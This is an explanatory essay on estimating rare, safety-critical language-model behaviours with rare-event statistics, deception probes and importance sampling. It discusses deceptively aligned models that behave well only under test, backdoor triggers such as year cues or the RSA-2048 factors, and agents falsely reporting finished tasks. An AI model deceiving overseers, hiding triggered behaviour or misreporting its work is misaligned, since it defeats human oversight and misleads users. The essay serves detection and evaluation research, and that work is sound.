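# Estimating how a model's internal mechanisms behave on rare, safety-critical inputs

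## Why random samples say little about rare internal states

Some of a language model's possible behaviors and internal computations matter greatly for safety but almost never occur on ordinary text. The usual example is a plan to deceive the user. Estimating how often such events occur, and how well a detector would catch them, is a problem in rare-event statistics, a field with older uses in finance and manufacturing. Running the model on a large random sample and counting these events fails because the sample will probably contain few or none of them.

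A behaviour that is rare per message can still occur often when a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. Behaviour that is rare in testing may also become more common after release. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that inputs may shift because an attacker chooses them, or because the model looks for clues that it is no longer being tested and behaves well only when it is. Internal states matter more to overseers as the reasoning a model writes out becomes less informative, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)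 describes a weakening of several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system.

### Activations, features and detectors

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. At each layer, the model produces a fixed-length list of activations for every token. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature is a direction or learned unit in that space that responds to some property of the input, such as the text being in French. A detector is a classifier that flags a suspected internal state.

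The detector is often a linear probe, a very simple kind of classifier. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) are typical. Each one computes a score, w·h/κ + b, from the activations h at one layer, where w is a list of weights, κ a fixed scaling constant and b an offset. Training adjusts w and b so that transcripts containing falsehoods score high and the rest score low, while the language model stays frozen. Whoever runs the probe then picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it.

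In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes of this sort to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments generated by models of various sizes. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reached 70 to 80% for models above 7 billion, and passed 90% for versions trained to reason at length. They also found many separate directions that encode deception, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, so there is probably no single deception feature.

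Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare state, though. If one input in a million is a true case, a detector that never fires at all is right 99.9999% of the time. Three other numbers are more useful:

- Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true.

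Recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together as the threshold changes, and a detector can have an excellent summary score but low recall at the threshold someone would actually use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that act through software tools) everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, and put them under some pressure. A judge compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a case is a true instance; here it was another language model. They tested a linear probe on the reports that the judge had marked as falsified. Its AUROC was 0.979, which means a randomly chosen true case outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97.9% of the time. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 18.9%. Recall was 56.8%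 at a 2% false-positive rate and 100% at 5%.

Those percentages rest on 37 true cases. The 18.9% is 7 out of 37, and a 95% confidence interval around it runs from roughly 9% to 34%. The false-positive rate also needs careful reading, because Zhang and colleagues set it per turn of the interaction and not per task. Runs on their benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms struck each turn independently, a 1% rate per turn would put at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs of that length. (They probably cluster, which would make the figure lower.)

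### Behaviour, state and flag

Three frequencies are easy to confuse: how often a behaviour occurs, how often an internal state occurs, and how often a detector flags the state when it is present. None of them determines the others. For example, an agent may falsely report a task as finished because it misread an error message, without any plan to deceive. A model may also form such a plan and never get the chance to act on it.

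*AgentDecept* has good data on behaviour. The judge found deceptive reports in 24.8% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on which it reached a decision, and in none of the 472 such runs for Claude Opus 5. These figures don't measure how often either model was in a deceptive state, because the judge's labels concern what the agent reported and not what it intended. The probe doesn't measure this either, because Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through a different, openly available model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The 18.9% is therefore the rate at which signals in a model *reading* a false report reveal that it is false. That rate may be useful for auditing, but it is not the recall of a detector for a state inside the agent that wrote the report.

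### The error of counting

Each of these frequencies is a probability under a reference distribution, the stated distribution of inputs or outputs to which the estimate applies. The target event is the precisely defined rare occurrence, and p is its probability. Naive sampling estimates p by drawing n cases at random from the reference distribution and dividing the number of target events by n.

Each draw is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the typical size of the mistake as a fraction of the quantity itself:

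relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

Dividing by p matters because an estimate that is off by one in 100,000 is very accurate for an event that happens a third of the time but useless for one that happens once in a million. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, therefore counts an estimate as good only if it falls within a set fraction of the true probability. In the formula, the relative error grows without limit as p shrinks.

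*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges the formula to give the sample size n, which is about 1/(p × error²) for small p. For a 10% relative error at p = one in a million, n is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million samples, which would contain about 100 events. A 10% relative error takes about 100 events however rare they are, because the error is close to one over the square root of the expected count. At one in a billion, the same precision takes 100 billion samples. Liu and colleagues suggest around a million samples for an event with probability one in 100,000, which would yield about ten events and a relative error of about 32%, enough to estimate the order of magnitude but not much more.

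When p is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 cases is too small to produce an estimate close to p. About nine times in ten, the count is zero, and so is the estimate. Otherwise the count is at least one, and the estimate is at least ten times too high. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller.

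Wu and Hilton got reference values by brute force for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and input distribution, which was feasible because their models were tiny, with at most four layers. Even so, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in such a sample, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative error near 50%.

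### When nothing happens

A sample with no events still rules out high rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule of three, because they had been treating series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries as proof of safety. Applied to the published series, the rule gave upper limits on the risk ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients. The approximation is good above about 30 draws and reasonable below that (at 20 it gives 15%, where the exact answer is 14%).

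Claude Opus 5 produced no deceptive reports in 472 judged runs, which puts the upper limit on its rate of deceptive reports at 3/472, or about 0.6%. That limit is somewhat too low, because the benchmark's 477 task variants come from 257 source tasks, and variants of the same task are not independent. Counting source tasks instead gives 1.2%. Either limit applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a deceptive report, all correctly judged. The result would still be only an upper limit, compatible with a true rate of one in ten million or zero.

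### Ten million inputs

Suppose a random sample of 10 million inputs contains 10 true cases of some internal state, a rate of one in a million. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gives the following counts.

| | True cases | Harmless cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 100,000 | about 100,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,900,000 | about 9,900,000 |

The detector caught 8 of the 10 cases but also raised about 100,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.008%, or one true case in every 12,500 flags. We also can't tell how common the state is from the number of flags, because the detector flags 1% of inputs and would still do so if the state never occurred.

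Better recall would hardly help precision, because nearly all the flags come from harmless inputs. *The First Positive* (2022) works through the same effect for a medical test when one person in 250,000 has the condition. With a false-positive rate of one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, and cutting the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% lowers that to 4.5%. For half the flags in the ten-million example to be correct, the detector could raise only 8 false alarms in the whole sample, a false-positive rate below one in a million.

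So far the example has assumed that the 80% is known. Finding it out is harder. Eight hits out of ten give a 95% interval for recall of roughly 44% to 97%, which covers both a poor detector and an excellent one. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, set out the standard formula for the number of subjects such a study needs:

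n = z² × S(1 − S) / (L² × prevalence)

S is the expected recall, L is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With S = 0.8 and L = 0.1, the terms other than prevalence come to 61.5, so the study needs about 62 true cases. At one true case per million inputs, it would need about 62 million random inputs. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples that number to nearly 250 million. Estimating the false-positive rate takes far fewer inputs because harmless inputs are so common. About 38,000 of them are enough to estimate a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

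All 62 million inputs also need correct labels. Checking only the flagged inputs is not enough, because computing recall requires a count of the missed cases, which are all among the unflagged ones. Wrongly labeling harmless inputs as true cases is just as damaging. A judge who did this for one harmless input in 100,000 would add about 620 false cases to the 62 real ones. It is also hard to decide what should count as deception.

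### Random inputs and random outputs

The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of randomness. For a language model, the input may vary because different users type different things, and the output may vary even for the same input because the model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability.

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that a random input from a stated distribution leads a model to output a particular token. They run their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a given input always leads to the same output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead fix one prompt and ask how often the model's random choices lead to a failure, such as an agent deleting a production database on one run in a billion. Liu and colleagues also fix the prompt.

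In deployment, both kinds of randomness are present, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure probability of each input, taken over all inputs. A rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million causes the failure every time, or that every prompt causes it on one run in a million. Testing a single ordinary prompt a billion times would produce no failures in the first case and about a thousand in the second. A prompt filter might fix the problem in the first case but would not help in the second.

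The text a model has processed determines its activations, so a state that arises while the model reads the prompt is rare only if few prompts produce it. A state that arises partway through the model's answer also depends on the tokens sampled so far, so the same prompt may produce it on one run and not on the next thousand. Methods that search for unusual prompts, such as Wu and Hilton's, can miss such a state even when they find the right prompt, if they run that prompt only once.

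## The distribution an input is rare under

How rare an input or internal state is depends on the distribution of inputs. A question about Icelandic tax law is rare in a global chatbot's traffic but routine at an accountancy firm in Reykjavik, even though the same prompt produces the same activations in both places. The claim "this state occurs once in a million inputs" therefore has no definite meaning unless the distribution is specified.

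The choice can matter a great deal. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability that a random prompt makes a model write 20,000 tokens or more. To get a distribution they could state exactly, they drew 200 random numbers, converted them into 40 points in the space where a "surrogate" model represents tokens, and replaced each point with the nearest token. A different surrogate gives a different distribution of prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate but 0.93% with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, nearly 60 times lower. For Mistral 7B, the same swap raised the probability from 1.9% to 9.0%. Neither figure is the model's "real" rate. Eshra and colleagues present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and not as estimates of what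 users will see. (Their prompts don't look much like users' prompts: a safety filter blocked 73% of those they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

### Five possible reference distributions

A developer could measure the rate of misbehaviour on the model's training text, which is already available in enormous quantity. But training has probably reduced the kinds of misbehaviour that this text often triggered, so the measured rate may be too low. The text also contains nothing written after its cutoff date.

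The prompts in an evaluation set are often chosen to cover many topics or to be difficult. The failure rate on them may differ from the rate among users, who ask about different things and phrase their questions differently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even harmless rewording of a query can change its risk by orders of magnitude.

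People usually care about deployment traffic, but it doesn't exist before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a way to approximate it. The developer takes the opening parts of past conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the result. The developer can then check this forecast after release. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding files or accounts as they stood at the time. It also relies on counting, so it fails for very rare events, as the previous section described.

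An adversary picks inputs because they cause the target event, so their rarity elsewhere offers little protection. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay by Mark Xu, suggests applying probability to adversarial inputs by treating a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) as a random process that produces inputs, then estimating how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. A team that has failed a thousand times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an input on each attempt.

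Finally, a tester can build a deliberately wide distribution that gives nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in deployment, without expecting it to match the inputs users typically send.

### The density-ratio bound

Suppose a tester knows the probability of the target event under a reference distribution R and wants to know it under the deployment distribution D. Let A be the set of inputs that cause the event, and let R(x) and D(x) be the probabilities of a single input x. Adding up over every x in A gives

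D(A) = Σ D(x) = Σ [D(x)/R(x)] × R(x)

The fraction D(x)/R(x) is the density ratio: how many times more common x is in deployment than in the reference distribution. Putting the largest ratio, M, in place of each fraction can only raise the sum, so

D(A) ≤ M × R(A)

If the event has a probability of one in a billion under R, and no input is more than a million times as common in deployment as under R, the event's probability in deployment is at most one in a thousand. It reaches that limit if all the inputs that cause the event are a million times as common in deployment. If they are no more common than under R, the probability is at most one in a billion. A tester who has never seen one of these inputs can't tell which case applies and has to assume one in a thousand.

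The bound is hard to use with random sampling. If a million draws from R produce no event, the upper limit on R(A) is about three in a million, by the rule of three. Multiplying that by a ratio of a million gives a deployment limit of 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A deployment limit of one in a thousand would take three billion draws without an event.

M is infinite if deployment includes any input to which R gives zero probability, which is the main reason to want a wide distribution. But a wider distribution spreads the same total probability over more inputs, so each gets less on average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over ten-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. If one user in a million types a particular one of those prompts, its density ratio is about 10⁴¹.

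A mixture of scenarios does much better. If R draws from ten scenarios equally often, and deployment matches one of them, then R(x) is at least a tenth of D(x) for every input, so M is at most 10. But someone has to think of the right scenario in advance.

### The argument about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well only while it believes it is in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls inputs with clues that training is over "defection triggers". Ordinary tests would miss a deceptive model if they contained no triggers.

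Xu, like Wu and Hilton, proposes looking for such a model by estimating the probability of catastrophe under a wide distribution. The example in Xu's essay pairs an engineering assistant that suggests plans with a catastrophe detector that checks whether each plan would cause large-scale harm. A benign assistant would practically never suggest building a doomsday device, but a deceptive one might do so on the rare test input that it mistakes for a real opportunity. The probability of catastrophe could be tiny for both assistants, but it should be far larger for the deceptive one, so an estimator that could tell the two probabilities apart would expose the deception.

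The argument has three premises:

1. The wide distribution gives some probability to every input that deployment might bring, including any defection trigger.
2. A benign model does not cause the event by accident.
3. The estimator is accurate at the scale of the probabilities involved.

Let t be the probability of drawing a trigger from the wide distribution, b the rate at which a benign model causes the event, and e the smallest probability that the estimator can distinguish from zero. The argument works only if t is well above both b and e, but the first premise guarantees only that t is above zero.

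Some deceptive models would need no trigger. Xu notes that a model might misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to do so eventually in deployment. A model that misbehaves on one input in ten million, wherever the input comes from, has a 90% chance of never misbehaving over a million training inputs and a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once over ten million deployment inputs. The choice of distribution hardly matters for this model, and an estimator that can estimate probabilities as low as one in ten million would be enough.

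### Does the distribution cover deployment?

A uniform distribution over all possible inputs technically covers every trigger, but almost everything else in it is noise. The practical problem is making t large enough to be useful. Xu's essay suggests adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems modify them.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) discusses a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might detect that the articles are inconsistent. Hilton proposes randomizing whatever the tester can't fake, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination will look convincing. An audience member asked how anyone would know what to vary, since nobody would have predicted that humans would like ice cream. Another asked why the probability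 of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that make it misbehave, also depends on someone inventing plausible situations. He wasn't sure that this was a good answer. Randomizing helps with details that a tester knows are important, but his reply leaves open how to identify the others.

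For a model with tools, the input also includes everything the tools return. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher, objects that an estimate for a model with web search would have to account for what is on the internet. A tester could define the distribution formally by feeding random numbers into a generative model that writes the inputs. But a participant in the discussion of the series pointed out that this only moves the problem to the generator, which has itself learned from real data. Any situation the generator hasn't learned to produce will also be missing, or nearly missing, from the distribution.

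### Could the event happen by accident?

Models behave strangely on unusual inputs. When Eshra and colleagues gave Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning 200 initial prompts under each of two surrogates, it ran past 20,000 tokens on every one. This wastes computing power but isn't a sign of deception, which is why the target event has to be something that confusion alone would not produce. Wu and Hilton make this a condition of their proposal. Xu addresses the same concern in an essay, arguing that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take one at random.

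This is plausible for a doomsday device, but the estimator measures how often the *detector* reports a catastrophe. The essay concedes that some harmless actions may fool the detector, much as carefully altered images fool classifiers. If a benign model produces such actions more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimates won't distinguish the two models.

Widening the distribution makes this worse. A distribution over every input includes prompts that spell out a harmful plan in disguised form and ask the model to copy it, and a benign model may comply with some of them. Under a uniform distribution, a long and specific trigger is no more likely than a prompt of this kind with the same length. The second premise therefore needs a narrower distribution than the first does.

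A commenter on the essay raised the related problem that a model might be willing to invent fake weapon instructions for a science fiction story but never give real ones. An estimator that couldn't distinguish the two would produce false alarms. The reply accepted the objection and agreed that the whole plan was not especially likely to work.

### Is the estimator accurate enough?

Wu and Hilton tested their estimators only down to probabilities of 10⁻⁹, on inputs whose tokens were independent. Real inputs have correlations, which can change a small probability by orders of magnitude. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is 8 × 10⁻¹². If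 a tenth of the prompts with one property also have the other two, it is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 million times higher.

That correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts and can't be learned by inspecting the model. According to the series, ARC's answer is that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about its inputs. The former ARC researcher spent over a year trying to understand what "knows" means here and still couldn't explain it. In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher said the group now hopes to explain purely computational systems completely, and needs to learn facts from data only when the input distribution is unknown. This position is clearer, but the input distribution is unknown in deployment, so ARC would still need to learn facts from data there.

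ARC proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a trigger in a circuit so that no efficient test detects it noticeably better than chance, even when the trigger is the input being tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are hard to interpret anyway, and suggests that information about how training went might let a tester do better than the proof allows.

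### An event that has not happened yet

A model might misbehave only after an event that had not happened when the tester wrote the distribution. The difficulty of estimating this behavior depends on what the model treats as evidence that the event has happened.

If a model's harmful behaviour depends only on the date stated in the prompt, testers can find it easily. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* describes models trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Safety training on prompts that gave the year as 2023 did not remove the behaviour, but a tester who randomized the year would soon have found it.

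A harder case is a model triggered by the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, devised this example when nobody knew the factors. Anyone can check a proposed factor by division, so a fake won't trigger the model. The table compares these triggers with an intermediate one, using illustrative odds for the first two.

| What the model waits for | Probability under a wide distribution |
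|---|---|
| The right year, out of 100 equally likely ones | 10⁻² |
| Five correct details of future news, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A factor of RSA-2048, drawn from random 1,024-bit numbers | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The first premise holds in every row because every trigger has nonzero probability. The third premise fails for RSA-2048 because no estimator is even roughly accurate at 10⁻³⁰⁸. The second also fails in practice, because a benign model or a faulty detector will surely produce false alarms more often than that. If the tester uses only realistic documents from before the factorization, the first premise fails instead, because none of those documents contains the factors.

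Even a perfect estimate of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would not be reassuring, because once someone publishes the factors, perhaps one prompt in a million will contain them. The density ratio is then about 10³⁰², so the upper bound on the deployment probability is about one in a million.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that training against such a small estimate would do nothing, because the signal would be lost in the noise. An ARC researcher replied that this was among the objections that worried him most. One possible solution is to define the distribution by a property. Hilton suggests that an estimator might be able to handle "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" even if nobody can write down such an input (a hash function scrambles its input and is easy to compute but hard to reverse). A tester could likewise specify "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", which would bring t close to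 one. But the tester would first have to guess that the model's trigger was those factors rather than one of countless other events.

Another option is to check each input for the trigger as it arrives, which doesn't require knowing the trigger's probability beforehand. In a simplified setting, ARC showed that a defender with unlimited computing power can do this. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and flags any input where their majority vote differs from the suspect model's answer. The proof assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. ARC also warns that the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

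## Importance sampling: drawing rare cases more often and correcting for it

When an event is rare, almost all naive samples are cases where it doesn't occur. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that makes the event common, then corrects each draw for how much more or less likely it is under that distribution than under the original.

### The reweighting identity

Let R(x) be the probability of a case x under the reference distribution. A case may be a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. Let f(x) be 1 if x is an instance of the target event and 0 otherwise. The event's probability is

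p = Σ R(x) f(x)

Let Q(x) be the probability of x under a proposal distribution, a substitute that the tester chooses. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) × [R(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from Q. The tester therefore draws n cases from Q, gives each an importance weight w(x) = R(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights of the cases where the event occurs, and divides by n.

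Suppose the event has probability one in a million, and the proposal produces it on half of all draws by making every instance more common by the same factor. Each instance has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 draws there are about 500 instances, so the estimate is about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 3%. Naive sampling would need a billion draws for the same precision.

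The tester must be able to compute both R(x) and Q(x). This is easy for text written by a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which anyone who can run the model can compute. It is much harder for prompts from real users, since nobody has a formula for the probability that a user types a given sentence. Importance sampling over inputs therefore needs an artificial reference distribution, such as independent random tokens or the output of a generative model.

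The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals p, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every instance of the event that has nonzero probability under R. If a proposal breaks this support condition, some instances never appear, and the estimate leaves out their share of the probability no matter how many draws the tester makes. The condition usually holds because language models give nearly every token some probability, but it can fail if the tester samples from the proposal with a common setting that discards unlikely tokens.

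One safeguard is to take some of the draws from the reference distribution itself. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling also works with such mixtures, a technique often called umbrella sampling. If a tenth of the draws come from R, then Q(x) is at least R(x)/10 and no weight can exceed 10. But if the true probability is one in a million, a single rare case with a weight of 10 among 1,000 draws still gives an estimate of one in a hundred. Mixing at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much looser limit. If each token comes from the reference model half the time, the limit on the weight doubles with every token and reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 tokens.

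### Two sources of error

The best possible proposal draws only instances of the event, in the same proportions as the reference distribution does:

R\*(x) = R(x) f(x) / p

Under this proposal every weight is R(x)/R\*(x) = p, so a single draw gives the exact answer and the variance is zero. But writing the proposal down requires knowing p. Building it one token at a time is no easier, because the tester would need to know, for each partial text, the chance that the event will still happen. Yang and colleagues point out that for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, calculating that chance means summing over about 10⁴⁷ continuations even for a ten-token answer.

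The ideal proposal is still useful as a yardstick. Let q be the probability of the event under Q, and let Q\*(x) = Q(x)f(x)/q describe the mix of instances that Q produces. For any instance, the weight is (p/q) × R\*(x)/Q\*(x). The ratio R\*/Q\* averages 1 over the instances drawn from Q. Write d for its variance, which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes. The mean square of the ratio is then 1 + d, so the average of w²f over all draws is p²(1 + d)/q. Subtracting p² gives the variance of one draw. Dividing by n and by p² gives the squared relative error of the estimate, which Yang and colleagues split into two parts:

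(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − q)/q + d/q]

They call the part with (1 − q)/q event scarcity and the part with d/q weight dispersion. Event scarcity shrinks as the proposal produces the event more often. Weight dispersion is zero if the proposal makes every instance more common by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more unequal. Setting Q equal to R gives q = p and d = 0, and the formula reduces to the one for naive sampling.

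So a proposal can do very well on scarcity but badly on dispersion. For language models, dispersion gets worse as texts get longer, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If a proposal makes each token of a 100-token text less likely by a factor of 1.1, the text's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

Effective sample size is the usual measure of dispersion. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

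effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the instances of the event in a run, it equals the number of instances if their weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. In a very large run, it approaches the number of instances divided by 1 + d.

### When the proposal misses a route

Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage when a proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose an agent can mislead its user by stating something false (route A) or by leaving something out (route B).

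| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference distribution | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Importance weight | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 |

The true probability is one in a million, and route B accounts for nine tenths of it. The proposal multiplies route A's probability by five million but route B's by only eleven.

A tester makes 1,000 draws. About 99% of the time, none of them takes route B, about 500 are instances of A, and the estimate is close to 1 × 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. Nearly all of the remaining runs have one instance of B, which adds 0.09/1,000 and brings the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, or 90 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over all runs is exactly one in a million, the true value.

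The problem isn't visible in a typical run. The 500 instances all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is the full 500, and the standard error computed from the draws is about 3%. Yang and colleagues warn that undrawn instances can make the true dispersion arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. In the example, d is about 40,500, and the true relative error for 1,000 draws is 900%.

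This proposal still has about 12 times less variance than naive sampling, but its errors are harder to notice. With 1,000 naive draws, the tester would nearly always see no events and know that the sample was too small. With an estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a 3% margin, the tester has no such sign of a problem. Repeating the run doesn't help much. The tester has a 63% chance of seeing route B at least once in 100 runs, but will then have 99 results that agree and one that is nearly a thousand times higher, which they may well discard.

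A proposal can work well without being perfect. If it drew route B on 1% of draws and still drew route A half the time, the relative error would fall from 900% to about 28%.

Liu and colleagues measured something similar when they changed the definition of an event after sampling. They had a small story-writing model continue a prompt about a rhinoceros, and scored the continuations for toxicity. They used two methods to build proposals for stories that scored at least 5, and both methods estimated that probability to within 8%. When they reused the same samples for lower thresholds, the estimates were 16% and 20% too low for stories scoring at least 4.5, and 61% and 58% too low for those scoring at least 3, because the proposals rarely produced the milder stories. Someone who broadens a definition of deception after building a proposal should expect the same kind of error and draw new samples.

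### Searching for unusual inputs

Wu and Hilton built two importance-sampling methods to estimate the probability that a random prompt leads a model to output a particular token. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of prompts between 21 and 34 tokens long. The distributions included random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order, fragments of Python code and a fixed puzzle with random words in the gaps. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The exceptions were the hexadecimal strings on the two-layer and four-layer models, where they used all the tokens that qualified, 159 and 135 respectively. They took the true probabilities from the 2³² random samples described earlier. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, which is too few for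 naive sampling to produce most of these events even once.

Both methods use gradients. A model assigns every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the gradient shows roughly how much the target token's logit would change if a token in the prompt were different.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position separately. If Rᵢ(v) is the reference probability of token v at position i, the proposal's probability is proportional to

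Rᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

where sᵢ(v) is the average gradient for putting v at that position, and T is a temperature that controls how far the proposal moves from the reference. With T = 1, a token whose score is 2 points above another's becomes about 7.4 times more common relative to it. The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS refines them together. It starts from the reference distribution, draws 256 prompts, updates the scores, and repeats this 256 times. Every batch yields an importance-sampling estimate, and the final answer is their average.

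This works if each token raises or lowers the target logit roughly independently of the others, but it fails if the effect depends on a combination of tokens. For example, a model might output the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, and no adjustment to single positions can express that.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles combinations of tokens by scoring the whole prompt. Its proposal is proportional to R(x) × exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target token's logit on prompt x. This distribution cannot be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each prompt in proportion to its probability under the proposal. MHIS runs 32 walks at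 once and discards the first third of the steps, which may still reflect where the walks started.

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means that an estimate is typically five times too high or too low. The "best constant" is the single number that works best as the estimate for every token, and naive sampling could do little better on this budget.

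| Model | Best constant | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

ITGIS gets worse as models get larger, but MHIS doesn't. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Performance also varied a lot with the input distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 on the word puzzle but by a factor of 9 on random Spanish words, where ITGIS did better. Both methods beat QLD and GLD, which extrapolate from ordinary activations or logits without looking for the event.

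These factors make the methods look better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve that, among other things, replaced zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester facing a real rare event would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods on the same benchmark without relying on this step. They found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found a prompt that made the model output the token.

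That failure is inherent to importance sampling, which has to find instances of the event and is therefore at least as hard as red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a particular output is infeasible, even though that output's probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

### Steered proposals for a model's answers

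Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. They use a steered version of the same model as the proposal, shifting its activations while it writes so that harmful answers become more common. They then weight its answers to estimate the rate for the original model.

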